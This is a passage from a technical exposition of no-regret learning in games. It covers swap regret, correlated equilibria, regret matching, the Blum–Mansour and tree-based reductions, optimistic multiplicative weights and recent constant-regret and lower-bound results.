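If driver 1 starts at 0.51 and driver 2 at 0.50, the first 20 rounds look much the same, because the sum settles while the difference is still small. But the difference grows by 15 percent a round. After 30 rounds driver 1 yields with probability 0.996 and driver 2 with probability 0.33. By round 37 they have reached (yield, dare) exactly, and they stay there, so the starting difference of one percentage point determines which driver yields. Welfare is 9, of which driver 2 gets 7. Driver 1 has no regret about yielding, since daring against a driver who always dares would earn 0 instead of 2.

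Every unequal start ends at the pure equilibrium in which the driver who was initially more likely to yield always yields. With this step size, the difference between the drivers' probabilities of yielding widens in every round, including rounds in which a probability hits 0 or 1, until it equals 1. Multiplicative weights with a small step splits the starting points in the same way, but it approaches the pure equilibria without reaching them. If the drivers respond to each other's actual moves instead of the probabilities, chance soon separates them even from identical starts.

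Chen and Lu's analysis of congestion games helps to explain the pattern. They show that when each player follows her own gradient, the players together perform a gradient step on one shared function, the potential. Chicken has a potential as well:

$$P(y_1,y_2) = 2y_1+2y_2-3y_1y_2.$$

The slope of the potential $P$ in each driver's direction is that driver's advantage from yielding. In the games that Chen and Lu study, the potential is convex, and players who reduce their costs reach its minimum. In Chicken, by contrast, the potential has two peaks of height 2, at the pure equilibria. The mixed equilibrium is a saddle point of height 4/3, which play can reach only along the line $y_1=y_2$. Welfare does not enter into $P$, which is only 1 at (yield, yield), where welfare is 12.

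In both runs play settles on one profile, and the average of the joint play converges to that profile. A single product profile that is a CCE is a Nash equilibrium, so the drivers can only end up at a Nash equilibrium and cannot reach the best CE, which has welfare 10.5. The regret theorem would allow the best CE, since a history in its proportions leaves neither driver with any regret. But the drivers would have to play (yield, yield) in half the rounds, and at that profile each driver's gradient points towards daring.

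## Convergence proofs: swap regret and correlated equilibrium

Gradient ascent and multiplicative weights keep external regret low, which guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), and the Moulin–Vial game has a CCE that is not a correlated equilibrium (CE). *Bounds for the Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria* (Goldberg and Roth, 2013) gives a simpler example from rock-paper-scissors, in which a mediator recommends the same random action to both players. Neither player gains by committing to one action in advance, but a player who hears "rock" can win by switching to paper.

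Players with low external regret can end up at this distribution. Suppose two players cycle through rock, paper and scissors together, and each switches permanently to multiplicative weights as soon as the other breaks the pattern. While the pattern lasts, no fixed action is more than one win ahead of the cycle. After a break, multiplicative weights limits the regret over the remaining rounds. Each player's external regret therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt T$ against any opponent, yet two players who both follow this rule tie in every round.

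### Low swap regret gives a correlated equilibrium

For a player who uses mixed strategies, swap regret after $T$ rounds is

$$S_p = \max_f \sum_{t=1}^T \sum_i s_p^t(i)\,\bigl[g_p^t(f(i)) - g_p^t(i)\bigr].$$

**Theorem.** If every player's swap regret after $T$ rounds is at most $S$, then the average joint play $\bar x$ is an $(S/T)$-approximate CE.

*Proof.* Fix a player $p$ and a replacement rule $f$. As in the proof for external regret, draw a joint action from $\bar x$ by first picking a random round $t$. Within a round, player $p$'s own action $i$ carries no information about the others' actions, so replacing it with $f(i)$ gains her $g_p^t(f(i)) - g_p^t(i)$ on average. Averaging over her actions and over the rounds gives

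$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar x}\bigl[u_p(f(a_p),a_{-p}) - u_p(a)\bigr] = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i s_p^t(i)\bigl[g_p^t(f(i)) - g_p^t(i)\bigr] \le \frac{S}{T}. \qquad ∎$$

A mediator who implements $\bar x$ by picking a round must keep that round secret. In Chicken, for example, the best CE puts probability 1/2 on (yield, yield), and a driver who learned that the mediator had picked a round where both yield would dare.

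Foster and Vohra proved the first result of this kind in 1997. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a link between equilibrium and calibrated forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecast a 30 percent chance, and likewise for every other number. Foster and Vohra's players make calibrated forecasts of their opponents' moves and play a best reply to them. In the rounds where a player chose action $i$ after a given forecast, the opponents' actual play matches the forecast, so $i$ was a best reply to their actual play. This holds for every forecast that led to $i$, so replacing $i$ with any other action in all those rounds would not have raised the player's average payoff.

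Low swap regret also protects a player against an opponent who plans ahead. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) cites several papers showing that such an opponent can manipulate players who use common external-regret rules. Anagnostides and colleagues recount that, against a player with low swap regret, the opponent cannot earn more in the long run than by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the player reply to it.

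However, the stronger guarantee can reduce welfare. In the Moulin–Vial game, it rules out the diagonal cycle, which has welfare 8, and leaves only the CE, which has welfare 6.

### Regret matching

In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), Hart and Mas-Colell proposed a rule that needs no forecasts. Each player keeps a table of regrets. The entry $D(i,j)$ is the total extra payoff she would have earned by playing $j$ in every past round in which she played $i$, divided by the number of rounds so far. If she played $i$ in the last round, she switches to $j$ with probability $\max\{D(i,j),0\}/\mu$ and otherwise repeats $i$. The constant $\mu$ is large enough that the switching probabilities always add up to less than 1.

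For example, suppose a driver in Chicken has dared in four of the first ten rounds, including the last, and the other driver yielded in one of those four. Daring earned her 7, and yielding in the same four rounds would have earned $6 + 3\cdot 2 = 12$. Averaged over all ten rounds, her regret for not yielding is $5/10 = 0.5$. With $\mu = 15$, she switches to yielding in the next round with probability $0.5/15 = 1/30$.

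Hart and Mas-Colell proved that when all players follow regret matching, the distribution of past play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. It need not converge to any single equilibrium in that set.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a variant. If the switching probabilities stayed fixed, the share of rounds that the player spends on each action would approach a distribution $s$ for which the flow into every action equals the flow out. Writing $D^+$ for the table with its negative entries set to zero, the balance condition is

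$$\sum_i s(i)\,D^+(i,j) = s(j)\sum_i D^+(j,i) \qquad\text{for every action } j.$$

Let the player use this $s$ directly as her mixed strategy. Whatever payoff vector $g$ the round then brings, the balance condition makes the changes in her regrets cancel when each is weighted by the current regret:

$$\sum_{i,j} D^+(i,j)\,s(i)\,[g(j)-g(i)] = 0.$$

Regrets that are already large therefore do not, on balance, get larger. If regrets are kept as running totals instead of averages, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the sum of the squared positive entries rises by at most $m-1$ per round. After $T$ rounds it is at most $(m-1)T$, so the swap regret is at most $\sqrt{m(m-1)T}$. For $m=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, 900,000 rounds are enough to bring the average swap regret per round down to $\varepsilon$.

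The published rule approximates this variant. After many rounds, a single round barely changes the average regrets, so the switching probabilities are almost constant for long stretches and the player's actual frequencies come close to $s$. The approximation holds only if the other players don't react too sharply to her last move. For example, in matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, an opponent could always play to beat her previous move. With $\mu$ just above 2, her switching probability then settles near 1/4, so she loses about three rounds in four and her regret grows in proportion to $T$. The variant avoids this problem because its bound holds for every sequence of payoffs.

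### The Blum–Mansour reduction

Blum and Mansour build a rule with low swap regret out of any rule with low external regret. The player runs $m$ copies of multiplicative weights, one for each of her actions. Copy $i$ looks for the best replacement for action $i$. In each round:

1. Copy $i$ proposes a mixed strategy $Q^t(i,\cdot)$. The $m$ proposals form the rows of a matrix $Q^t$.
2. The player finds a mixed strategy $s^t$ that the matrix leaves unchanged, $s^t(j) = \sum_i s^t(i)\,Q^t(i,j)$ for every $j$. This is the stationary distribution of the Markov chain that moves from action $i$ to action $j$ with probability $Q^t(i,j)$.
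3. She plays $s^t$ and observes the payoff vector $g^t$.
4. She gives copy $i$ the payoff vector $s^t(i)\,g^t$, and each copy makes its usual update.

For example, suppose a driver's copy for "yield" proposes yielding with probability 0.9 and her copy for "dare" proposes yielding with probability 0.3. The stationary distribution puts probability 0.75 on yielding, since $0.75\cdot 0.9 + 0.25\cdot 0.3 = 0.75$.

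The stationary distribution can be read in two ways. The player can draw her action directly from $s^t$, or she can draw a copy $i$ from $s^t$ and follow its proposal, and each action is equally likely under both procedures. Her payoff therefore equals the sum of what the copies earn. Copy $i$ earns at least as much as any fixed action $f(i)$ would have earned on the payoffs it received, minus its external regret $R_i$. Adding up the copies gives

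$$\sum_t \langle s^t, g^t\rangle \;\ge\; \sum_t\sum_i s^t(i)\,g^t(f(i)) - \sum_i R_i ,$$

so her swap regret is at most $\sum_i R_i$.

Bounding each $R_i$ by the full $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$ would give a total of $m\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$, which is too pessimistic, because the copies share one unit of probability per round. The payoffs of copy $i$ lie between 0 and $s^t(i)$, so the earlier argument for multiplicative weights gives

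$$R_i \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{8}\sum_t s^t(i).$$

The last term sums to only $\eta T/8$ over the copies, so with $\eta = \sqrt{8m\ln m/T}$ the swap regret is at most $\sqrt{mT\ln m/2}$. An $\varepsilon$-approximate CE then takes $m\ln m/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, ten times as many as a CCE when $m=10$. For $m=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 115,000 rounds with a step size of 0.04. If projected gradient ascent replaces multiplicative weights, the same calculation gives a swap regret of at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{m(m-1)T}$, which means 225,000 rounds for the same $m$ and $\varepsilon$.

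Each round also takes more memory and computation, because the player stores and updates $m^2$ weights instead of $m$ and must solve a linear system to find $s^t$. Peng and Rubinstein estimate about $m^2$ operations per round, and so about $m^3$ in total for a fixed error.

They also recall that swap regret of order $\sqrt{mT\log m}$ is the best possible for a player who must commit to a single action in each round against an adaptive opponent. When all players use "optimistic" updates, which anticipate the next payoffs, swap regret grows only logarithmically in $T$, so convergence is faster. For arbitrary payoffs, Blum and Mansour left open whether a player who commits to a mixed strategy could achieve low swap regret in far fewer than $m$ rounds.

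### Learning on several time scales

Peng and Rubinstein answered this question in 2023, as did Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, independently, in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*. Both methods run copies of an external-regret rule at different speeds instead of assigning one copy to each action.

The player runs $d$ copies over a game of $T = M^d$ rounds. Copy $k$ keeps its strategy fixed for $M^{k-1}$ rounds, updates on the average payoffs of those rounds, and restarts after $M$ updates. With $M=10$ and $d=3$, the fastest copy updates every round and restarts every 10 rounds, the middle copy updates every 10 rounds and restarts every 100, and the slowest updates every 100 rounds over the whole 1,000. In each round the player plays the plain average of the $d$ current strategies. Dagan and colleagues arrange the copies as the nodes of a tree with one leaf per round, so the current copies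 lie on the path from the root to the current leaf.

To bound the swap regret, let $V_k$ be the average payoff per round from playing the best fixed action in hindsight in each block of $M^k$ rounds. The action can change every round for $V_0$ and stays the same for the whole game for $V_d$. Let $\delta$ be the average external regret of the basic rule after $M$ updates.

- Copy $k$ earns at least $V_k - \delta$ per round, because it competes with the best fixed action in each of its blocks of $M^k$ rounds.
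- After any replacement of actions, copy $k$ earns at most $V_{k-1}$, because its strategy is constant over stretches of $M^{k-1}$ rounds, so the replaced strategy is constant too.

Replacement therefore gains copy $k$ at most $V_{k-1} - V_k + \delta$. Averaged over the copies, the differences cancel except at the ends:

$$\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^d (V_{k-1}-V_k+\delta) = \frac{V_0-V_d}{d}+\delta \;\le\; \frac1d+\delta.$$

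The number of actions enters only through $\delta$, which is at most $\sqrt{\ln m/(2M)}$ for multiplicative weights. To reach an error of 0.5 with a billion actions, three copies need $M = 374$ and about 52 million rounds, while the Blum–Mansour reduction needs about 41 billion. With ten actions, the reduction needs fewer rounds, 46 against about 74,000.

This method is impractical for small errors because the number of rounds is exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. Peng and Rubinstein give an explicit count of $(16\ln m/\varepsilon^2)^{2/\varepsilon}$ rounds, which is about $10^{1113}$ for $m=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The algorithm of Dagan and colleagues uses only order $m$ operations per round on average and order $m/\varepsilon$ in the worst round. For a fixed error, a central solver can therefore find an approximate CE in time almost proportional to $nm$. Li and colleagues adapt this method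 to quantum computers and again replace $m$ with $\sqrt m$.

The lower bounds show that the exponential dependence is unavoidable. Peng and Rubinstein construct payoff sequences, fixed before play starts, on which every learning rule has an expected swap regret of at least the order of

$$\min\Bigl\{\frac{T}{\log T},\ \sqrt{m^{1-o(1)}\,T}\Bigr\}.$$

The first term applies when there are many more actions than rounds. The average regret is then at least of order $1/\log T$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. By the second term, the only alternative is to play for nearly $m/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, roughly what the Blum–Mansour reduction needs. Up to smaller factors, no rule can do better against arbitrary payoffs than the better of the two methods.

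Dagan and colleagues prove a similar bound with a binary tree of actions. Play moves through the leaves from left to right, and in each round one action on the path from the root to the current leaf has payoff 1 and all others have payoff 0. Actions nearer the leaf are more likely to be the one with payoff 1, so a player who chooses an action high in the tree would have done slightly better with the next one down. She could undo this regret by sticking with her action after the path moves to the other branch, when the lower action always has payoff 0. To prevent this, each position in the tree has two actions, and halfway through the position's time on the path a coin toss decides whether the payoffs move from one to the other.

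### Games with very many strategies

In many games a strategy is a complete plan, and the number of plans is enormous. In a simple poker game where a player receives one of 20 hands and then folds, calls or raises, she has $3^{20}$ plans, about 3.5 billion, but 60 probabilities describe how she plays. These probabilities range over a convex set in $\mathbb{R}^d$ with $d = 60$, and her expected payoff is linear in them. External-regret rules such as projected gradient ascent can therefore work directly with the probabilities to approximate a CCE, but the Blum–Mansour reduction would need a copy of such a rule for each plan.

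In such games, the 2023 methods find an approximate CE in time polynomial in the size of the game tree for any fixed $\varepsilon$. But Anagnostides and colleagues prove that in some of these games every learning rule needs at least $\exp\bigl(c\min\{d^{1/14},\varepsilon^{-1/6}\}\bigr)$ rounds against arbitrary payoffs, where $c$ is a positive constant, so no rule's round count can be polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Computing an approximate CE can also be hard for methods other than learning. In two-player games where each player chooses a point in a $d$-dimensional cube and has a concave quadratic payoff, it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium once the error is small enough relative to the number of strategy profiles the CE may use. For games played on a tree, such as poker, it is still open whether some method other than learning could find a CE efficiently.

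These obstacles have led researchers to restrict the deviations. *Linear* correlated equilibrium rules out only replacements that are linear in the player's strategy. Let $X_p$ be the convex set of player $p$'s strategies, so that a recommendation is a point $x_p$ in $X_p$. A distribution is a linear correlated equilibrium if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_p(\phi(x_p),x_{-p}) - u_p(x)\bigr]\le 0$$

for every player $p$ and every map $\phi(x_p) = Ax_p + b$ that sends $X_p$ into itself. The maps with $A = 0$ ignore the recommendation and play a fixed strategy, so every linear correlated equilibrium is a CCE. Every CE is a linear correlated equilibrium, because a CE rules out all replacements. In an ordinary game with a list of $m$ actions, every replacement rule acts linearly on mixed strategies, and linear correlated equilibrium is then the same as CE.

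The following example separates the two. Player 1 makes two yes-or-no choices, written as 1 or 0, and player 2 chooses High or Low. If player 1's first choice is yes, she earns 1 against High and −1 against Low. If it is no, she earns 0. Her second choice affects nobody's payoff, and player 2 always earns 0. The mediator tosses two fair coins to pick player 1's two recommendations, and recommends High to player 2 when the coins match and Low when they differ.

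Player 1 earns 0 on average by obeying. She could earn 1/2 by choosing yes first exactly when her two recommendations match, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. A linear rule can only use a weighted sum of the two recommendations, and neither is informative on its own, so no linear rule gains anything. The distribution is therefore a linear correlated equilibrium.

*Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) shows that linear correlated equilibria can be computed efficiently in games with any convex strategy sets and payoffs linear in each player's strategy. The algorithm needs only a routine that checks whether a given point is a valid strategy and, if not, returns a plane separating it from the valid ones. It calls such routines polynomially many times and uses a version of the ellipsoid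 method, which also finds exact CEs in many succinct games. The paper also gives an efficient learning rule whose linear swap regret, the regret relative to the best linear replacement, vanishes against arbitrary payoffs.

The learning rule generalises the stationary distribution of Blum and Mansour. In each round the player has a candidate replacement, a linear map $\phi$, and plays a strategy that $\phi$ leaves unchanged, so $\phi$ would have gained her nothing in that round. For a general convex set, no efficient test can tell whether a linear map keeps all strategies inside the set. Daskalakis and colleagues avoid the test with a procedure that either finds a valid strategy that $\phi$ leaves unchanged, which is all the player needs, or produces a plane that separates $\phi$ from all the valid replacements.

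*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) gives a faster rule, with linear swap regret of order $d\sqrt T$, which is the best possible order for some strategy sets. Reducing the average linear swap regret to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

Learning rules can also handle somewhat richer deviations. Anagnostides and colleagues describe efficient methods for replacements given by low-degree polynomials. These methods would catch the deviation in the example above, since "the two recommendations match" can be written as the quadratic $x_1x_2+(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$.

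The table compares the guarantees for payoffs between 0 and 1. Its last column gives the computation each player does per round once she has her payoff vector.

| Method | Equilibrium | Rounds that guarantee error $\varepsilon$ | For $m=10$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | CCE | $\ln m/(2\varepsilon^2)$ | 11,513 | order $m$ |
| Regret matching, as published | CE | proved only in the limit | none | order $m$ |
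| Regret matching, played from the balanced distribution | CE | $m(m-1)/\varepsilon^2$ | 900,000 | order $m^2$ |
| Blum–Mansour with gradient ascent | CE | $m(m-1)/(4\varepsilon^2)$ | 225,000 | order $m^2$ |
| Blum–Mansour with multiplicative weights | CE | $m\ln m/(2\varepsilon^2)$ | 115,129 | order $m^2$ |
| Tree-based reduction | CE | $(16\ln m/\varepsilon^2)^{2/\varepsilon}$ | about $10^{1113}$ | order $m$ on average |
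| Linear swap regret, strategy sets of dimension $d$ | Linear correlated equilibrium | order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | order $10^6$ for $d=10$ | polynomial in $d$ |

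## Convergence proofs: faster rates and their limits

The regret bounds so far hold for any sequence of payoffs. When coin tosses determine the payoffs, no rule can keep external regret below the order of $\sqrt T$. In a repeated game, however, an action's expected payoff changes between rounds only when other players change their strategies, and players who use multiplicative weights with a small step size change theirs only slightly. If everyone learns this way, each payoff vector is a good forecast of the next one, and a rule that uses the forecast can have much lower regret.

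Plain multiplicative weights does not exploit this. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) recounts a 2020 result of Chen and Peng that when two players both use the rule with the same fixed step size, no bound of smaller order than $\sqrt T$ can hold for both players' regrets in every game.

### Counting the last payoffs twice

Optimistic multiplicative weights adds a forecast to the running totals. The player assumes that the next round will pay what the last one did, so she counts the last payoff vector twice:

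$$s^{t+1}(j) \;\propto\; e^{\eta\,[\,G^t(j)+g^t(j)\,]}.$$

The sign $\propto$ means that she rescales the numbers to sum to 1. After the next round she replaces the forecast with the actual payoffs, so each round counts twice only until the next one is played. Applied to gradient ascent, the same idea gives a step along $2g^t-g^{t-1}$, which adds the new forecast and subtracts the old one.

Matching pennies shows the effect. Let a win pay 1 and a loss −1, and let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. Player 1 wants the coins to match, and player 2 wants them to differ. Plain gradient ascent gives

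$$a \leftarrow a+2\eta b, \qquad b\leftarrow b-2\eta a.$$

With $\eta=0.05$, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium $a=b=0$ by $\sqrt{1.01}$, an increase of about 0.5 percent, so the strategies spiral outwards. If both players use the optimistic step instead, the distance soon shrinks by about 0.5 percent per round and the strategies spiral inwards.

In 2011, Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim reached an error of nearly $1/T$ in two-player zero-sum games. Rakhlin and Sridharan then showed that a simpler rule, which counts the last observation twice, was enough to achieve this. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to games with any number of players and any payoffs.

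### Regret bounded by the variation in payoffs

Their proof rests on one inequality. For payoffs between 0 and 1, an optimistic learner's external regret satisfies

$$R_p \;\le\; \alpha+\beta\sum_{t=1}^T\|g_p^t-g_p^{t-1}\|_\infty^2-\gamma\sum_{t=1}^T\|s_p^t-s_p^{t-1}\|_1^2 .$$

$\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest entry in absolute value and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Round 0 is a warm-up in which everyone plays the uniform strategy. For optimistic multiplicative weights, the constants are $\alpha=\ln m/\eta$, $\beta=\eta$ and $\gamma=1/(4\eta)$. The middle term adds up the forecast errors. The corresponding term for ordinary mirror descent uses the size of the payoffs instead of their changes, so it grows with $T$ even if the payoffs never change. The last term lowers the bound when the player's own strategy changes between rounds.

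In a game, one player's forecast error comes from the other players' movement. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1,

$$\|g_p^t-g_p^{t-1}\|_\infty\le\sum_{q\ne p}\|s_q^t-s_q^{t-1}\|_1 .$$

Squaring this and adding over all players gives at most $(n-1)^2$ times the players' total squared movement. With $\eta=1/(2(n-1))$, the deductions are large enough to cancel all the forecast errors, which leaves

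$$\sum_p R_p\le 2n(n-1)\ln m .$$

For two players with ten actions each, the two regrets together never exceed 9.3, however long they play.

This does not yet bound the error of the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), since one player's very negative regret could offset another's large positive regret.

In two-player zero-sum games this cannot happen. Tsuchiya notes that the sum of the two regrets is $T$ times the combined gain from best replies to the players' average strategies, so it is never negative. Take $\eta=1/4$ and let $M$ be the total squared movement of both players. Adding the two inequalities gives

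$$0\le R_1+R_2\le 8\ln m-\tfrac34M,$$

so $M\le\tfrac{32}{3}\ln m$. Each player's forecast errors add up to at most $M$, so each regret is at most $4\ln m+\tfrac14M\le\tfrac{20}{3}\ln m$. For ten actions that is about 15.4 at any horizon.

In general games the sum can be far below zero, and the argument fails. Syrgkanis and colleagues therefore use a smaller step size and bound the movement directly. An optimistic player moves by at most $2\eta$ per round, so

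$$R_p\le\frac{\ln m}{\eta}+4\eta^3(n-1)^2T .$$

With $\eta=(n-1)^{-1/2}T^{-1/4}$, this becomes $(\ln m+4)\sqrt{n-1}\;T^{1/4}$, and the error of the CCE falls as $T^{-3/4}$. Two players with ten actions each need about 5,400 rounds to guarantee an error of 0.01, compared with 11,513 for plain multiplicative weights. According to *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025), it is still open whether the inequality alone could give the best possible regret for each player.

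### From a power of T to a logarithm

In *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021), Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich proved that optimistic multiplicative weights keeps each player's regret to order $n\ln m\,(\ln T)^4$, which grows much more slowly in $T$ than $T^{1/4}$. They kept the same update rule but improved the analysis by controlling the round-to-round changes in payoffs, the changes in those changes, and so on to higher orders.

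This bound is of little use for games of practical length. *Cautious Optimism* notes that the proof works only when $T$ exceeds a large constant times $n(\ln T)^4$, and that the hidden constants in the regret bound are also very large. Even with a constant of 1, $(\ln T)^4$ is larger than $\sqrt T$ for every $T$ from 4 to about $2\times10^{11}$.

Cautious optimism deals with negative regret by changing the learner's pace. Let $u^t(j)=g^t(j)-\langle s^t,g^t\rangle$ be the advantage of action $j$ in round $t$, meaning how much more it would have paid than the player's actual mixture. Let $U^t(j)$ be the total advantage so far. The largest entry of $U^t$ is her external regret. She computes $r^t(j)=\eta\,[U^t(j)+u^t(j)]$ and plays

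$$s^{t+1}(j)\propto e^{\lambda r^t(j)},\qquad \lambda=\arg\max_{0<\lambda\le1}\Bigl\{(\alpha-1)\ln\lambda+\ln\sum_j e^{\lambda r^t(j)}\Bigr\},$$

where $\alpha$ is now a constant of order $(\ln m)^2$. As long as some action is close to her own record or ahead of it, $\lambda=1$ and this is the ordinary optimistic rule. If every action trails by about the same amount $\rho$ (measured in $r$), then $\lambda$ is about $(\alpha-1)/\rho$ once $\rho$ exceeds $\alpha-1$, so doubling her lead halves her pace. A player who is far ahead of every fixed action thus slows down, which limits how much her negative regret can offset the others' positive regret in the proof.

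The resulting regret is of order $n(\ln m)^2\ln T$. *Cautious Optimism* extends the pacing to a broad family of learning rules, and the players need not all use the same one. Each player's regret is then at most logarithmic in $T$, while the sum of regrets stays bounded. The 2015 results needed a different step size for each guarantee. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) applies the method to games that move between states depending on what the players do, and reduces the error there from order $(\ln T)^5/T$ to $\ln T/T$.

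Swap regret is easier to handle in one respect, because it is never negative. The rule that leaves every action unchanged gains exactly 0. The players' swap regrets therefore cannot sum to less than zero, so the argument for zero-sum games carries over to all games. Anagnostides and co-authors used this in 2022 to obtain swap regret of order $\ln T$, by running optimistic learners inside a reduction like that of Blum and Mansour. Their bound depends strongly on the number of actions, $m$. Yorulmaz and Basar give the error of the resulting correlated equilibrium (CE) as order $m^{2.5}\ln T/T$, compared with $(\ln m)^2\ln T/T$ for a CCE. With a thousand actions, $m^{2.5}$ is about 32 million and $(\ln m)^2$ is about 48. In August 2026 Tsuchiya reduced the growth of swap regret in $T$ to less than logarithmic.

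### Regret that stops growing

Three papers from August and September 2026 removed $T$ from the bound on external regret. Until then, the closest result was for clairvoyant multiplicative weights, whose regret is bounded only on a subset of about $T/\ln T$ rounds. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar proved a bound of order $n^{21}(\ln m)^4$ for every player, and Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos proved one of order $n^3(\ln m)^2$. Their algorithms forecast payoffs from many past rounds, and the forecasts become more complicated as the number of players grows.

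Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, need only the last round. With $c=2+\ln m$ and $\eta=1/(32\sqrt n)$, each player uses

$$s^{t+1}(j)\propto W\bigl(\eta U^t(j)\bigr)\,\bigl(1+4\eta u^t(j)\bigr),\qquad W(z)=\begin{cases}(1-z/c)^{-c}, & z\le0,\\ (1+z/c)^{c-2}, & z\ge0.\end{cases}$$

The function $W$ replaces the exponential, and the forecast multiplies the weight instead of being added to the running total. With two players and ten actions each, an action that is 100 ahead in total gets 2.6 times the weight of an action that is level, compared with 9.1 times under the exponential. An action that beat the player's mixture by 0.5 in the last round gets 4.4 percent more weight.

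The proof tracks a potential $\Psi_p$ for each player, a smoothed version of her largest total advantage. The potential starts below $3c$ and is always at least $c+\eta R_p$, where $R_p$ is her regret. If it never exceeds $4c$, her regret is at most $3c/\eta$. The argument that it never exceeds $4c$ has three parts.

1. **One round.** Let $w_j$ be the slope of the potential in the direction of action $j$. These slopes are proportional to the weights $W$. The advantages $u^t$ average to zero under the strategy she played, and combining this with the correction factor shows that the potential changes in round $t$ by at most
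$$2\eta^2\sum_j w_j\bigl(u^t(j)-u^{t-1}(j)\bigr)^2-\eta^2\sum_j w_j\,u^t(j)^2 .$$
The potential can therefore rise only because of forecast errors, and the negative term also limits how far her strategy moves.

2. **All players.** Soleymani and Piliouras measure movement by the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, the squared Hellinger distance. For players who randomise independently, the squared distance between two joint distributions is at most the sum of the players' own squared distances. The 2015 argument had to square a sum of movements, which cost an extra factor of $n-1$. Without that factor, the step size can be of order $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$.

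3. **Closing the loop.** The potential is positive even when regret is negative, so adding over the players hides nothing. The total squared movement of all players is at most $16nc$, however long they play. Putting this back into each player's own inequality keeps her potential below $4c$.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, each player's regret is therefore at most $96\sqrt n\,(2+\ln m)$, and after $T$ rounds the average joint play is a CCE with error at most

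$$\frac{96\sqrt n\,(2+\ln m)}{T}.$$

For two players with ten actions each, the new regret bound is about 584. Plain multiplicative weights guarantees $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$, which is about $1.07\sqrt T$. The new guarantee is better after about 296,000 rounds, when both errors are about 0.002. The optimistic rule of 2015 has a better guarantee than the new one until about 74 million rounds, when the error is about $8\times10^{-6}$. The table gives the number of rounds that guarantees each error in this game.

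| Rule | Bound on each player's regret | Error 0.01 | Error 0.0001 | Error 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$ | 11,513 | 115 million | 1.15 trillion |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights, 2015 bound | $(\ln m+4)\sqrt{n-1}\,T^{1/4}$ | 5,404 | 2.5 million | 1.2 billion |
| Multiplicative optimism | $96\sqrt n\,(2+\ln m)$ | 58,414 | 5.8 million | 584 million |

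The old rule compares better as the number of players $n$ grows, since its bound does not depend on $n$. With ten actions, multiplicative optimism overtakes it after about $148{,}000\,n$ rounds, or 15 million for 100 players.

The constant bound assumes that the game never changes, that every player uses the rule, and that every player sees the exact expected payoff of each of her actions after each round. A central solver that simulates the players can meet these conditions whenever it can compute expected payoffs, as in the example of the 100 drivers and ten roads. People who see only each other's moves don't observe exact expected payoffs, and the random variation in those moves brings back an error of order $1/\sqrt T$. Soleymani and Piliouras leave open whether bounded regret is possible with such noisy observations.

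They do protect a player whose opponents behave differently. She monitors her own potential and lowers the step size whenever the potential exceeds the level the proof allows, which never happens if everyone follows the rule. With this safeguard, her regret is at most $96\sqrt n\,(2+\ln m)+21\sqrt{T(2+\ln m)}$ against any payoffs. For ten actions, the second term alone is about 40 times the bound for multiplicative weights.

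### Lower bounds for deterministic rules

Tsuchiya's paper of November 2026 shows that, even in two-player zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1, no pair of deterministic rules can avoid a regret of order $\ln m$. Neither player knows the payoff matrix in advance, but each player's mixed strategy may depend on the numbers of actions, the number of rounds, and everything that either player has done and observed so far.

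If each player has at least $k2^k+1$ actions, then for any such pair of rules there is a payoff matrix on which the players' regrets sum to at least $k/3$ after $k$ rounds, and the sum never falls below $k/3$ later. With 897 actions, $k$ can be 7, so one player's regret is at least 7/6. Rescaling payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 makes this lower bound about 0.58, while the upper bound of $\tfrac{20}{3}\ln m$ derived above is about 45. Both bounds are of order $\ln m$, but they differ by a large constant factor.

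Tsuchiya builds the matrix $A$ while the two rules run. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the strategies they choose in round $t$.

1. Start from the zero matrix, and let $u_0$ be the vector of ones.
2. In round $t$, choose a vector $u_t$ that is orthogonal to $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and a vector $v_t$ that is orthogonal to $y_1,\dots,y_t$, with all entries between −1 and 1.
3. Add $\tfrac13(u_t-u_{t-1})v_t^{\top}$ to the matrix, and show each player the resulting payoffs.

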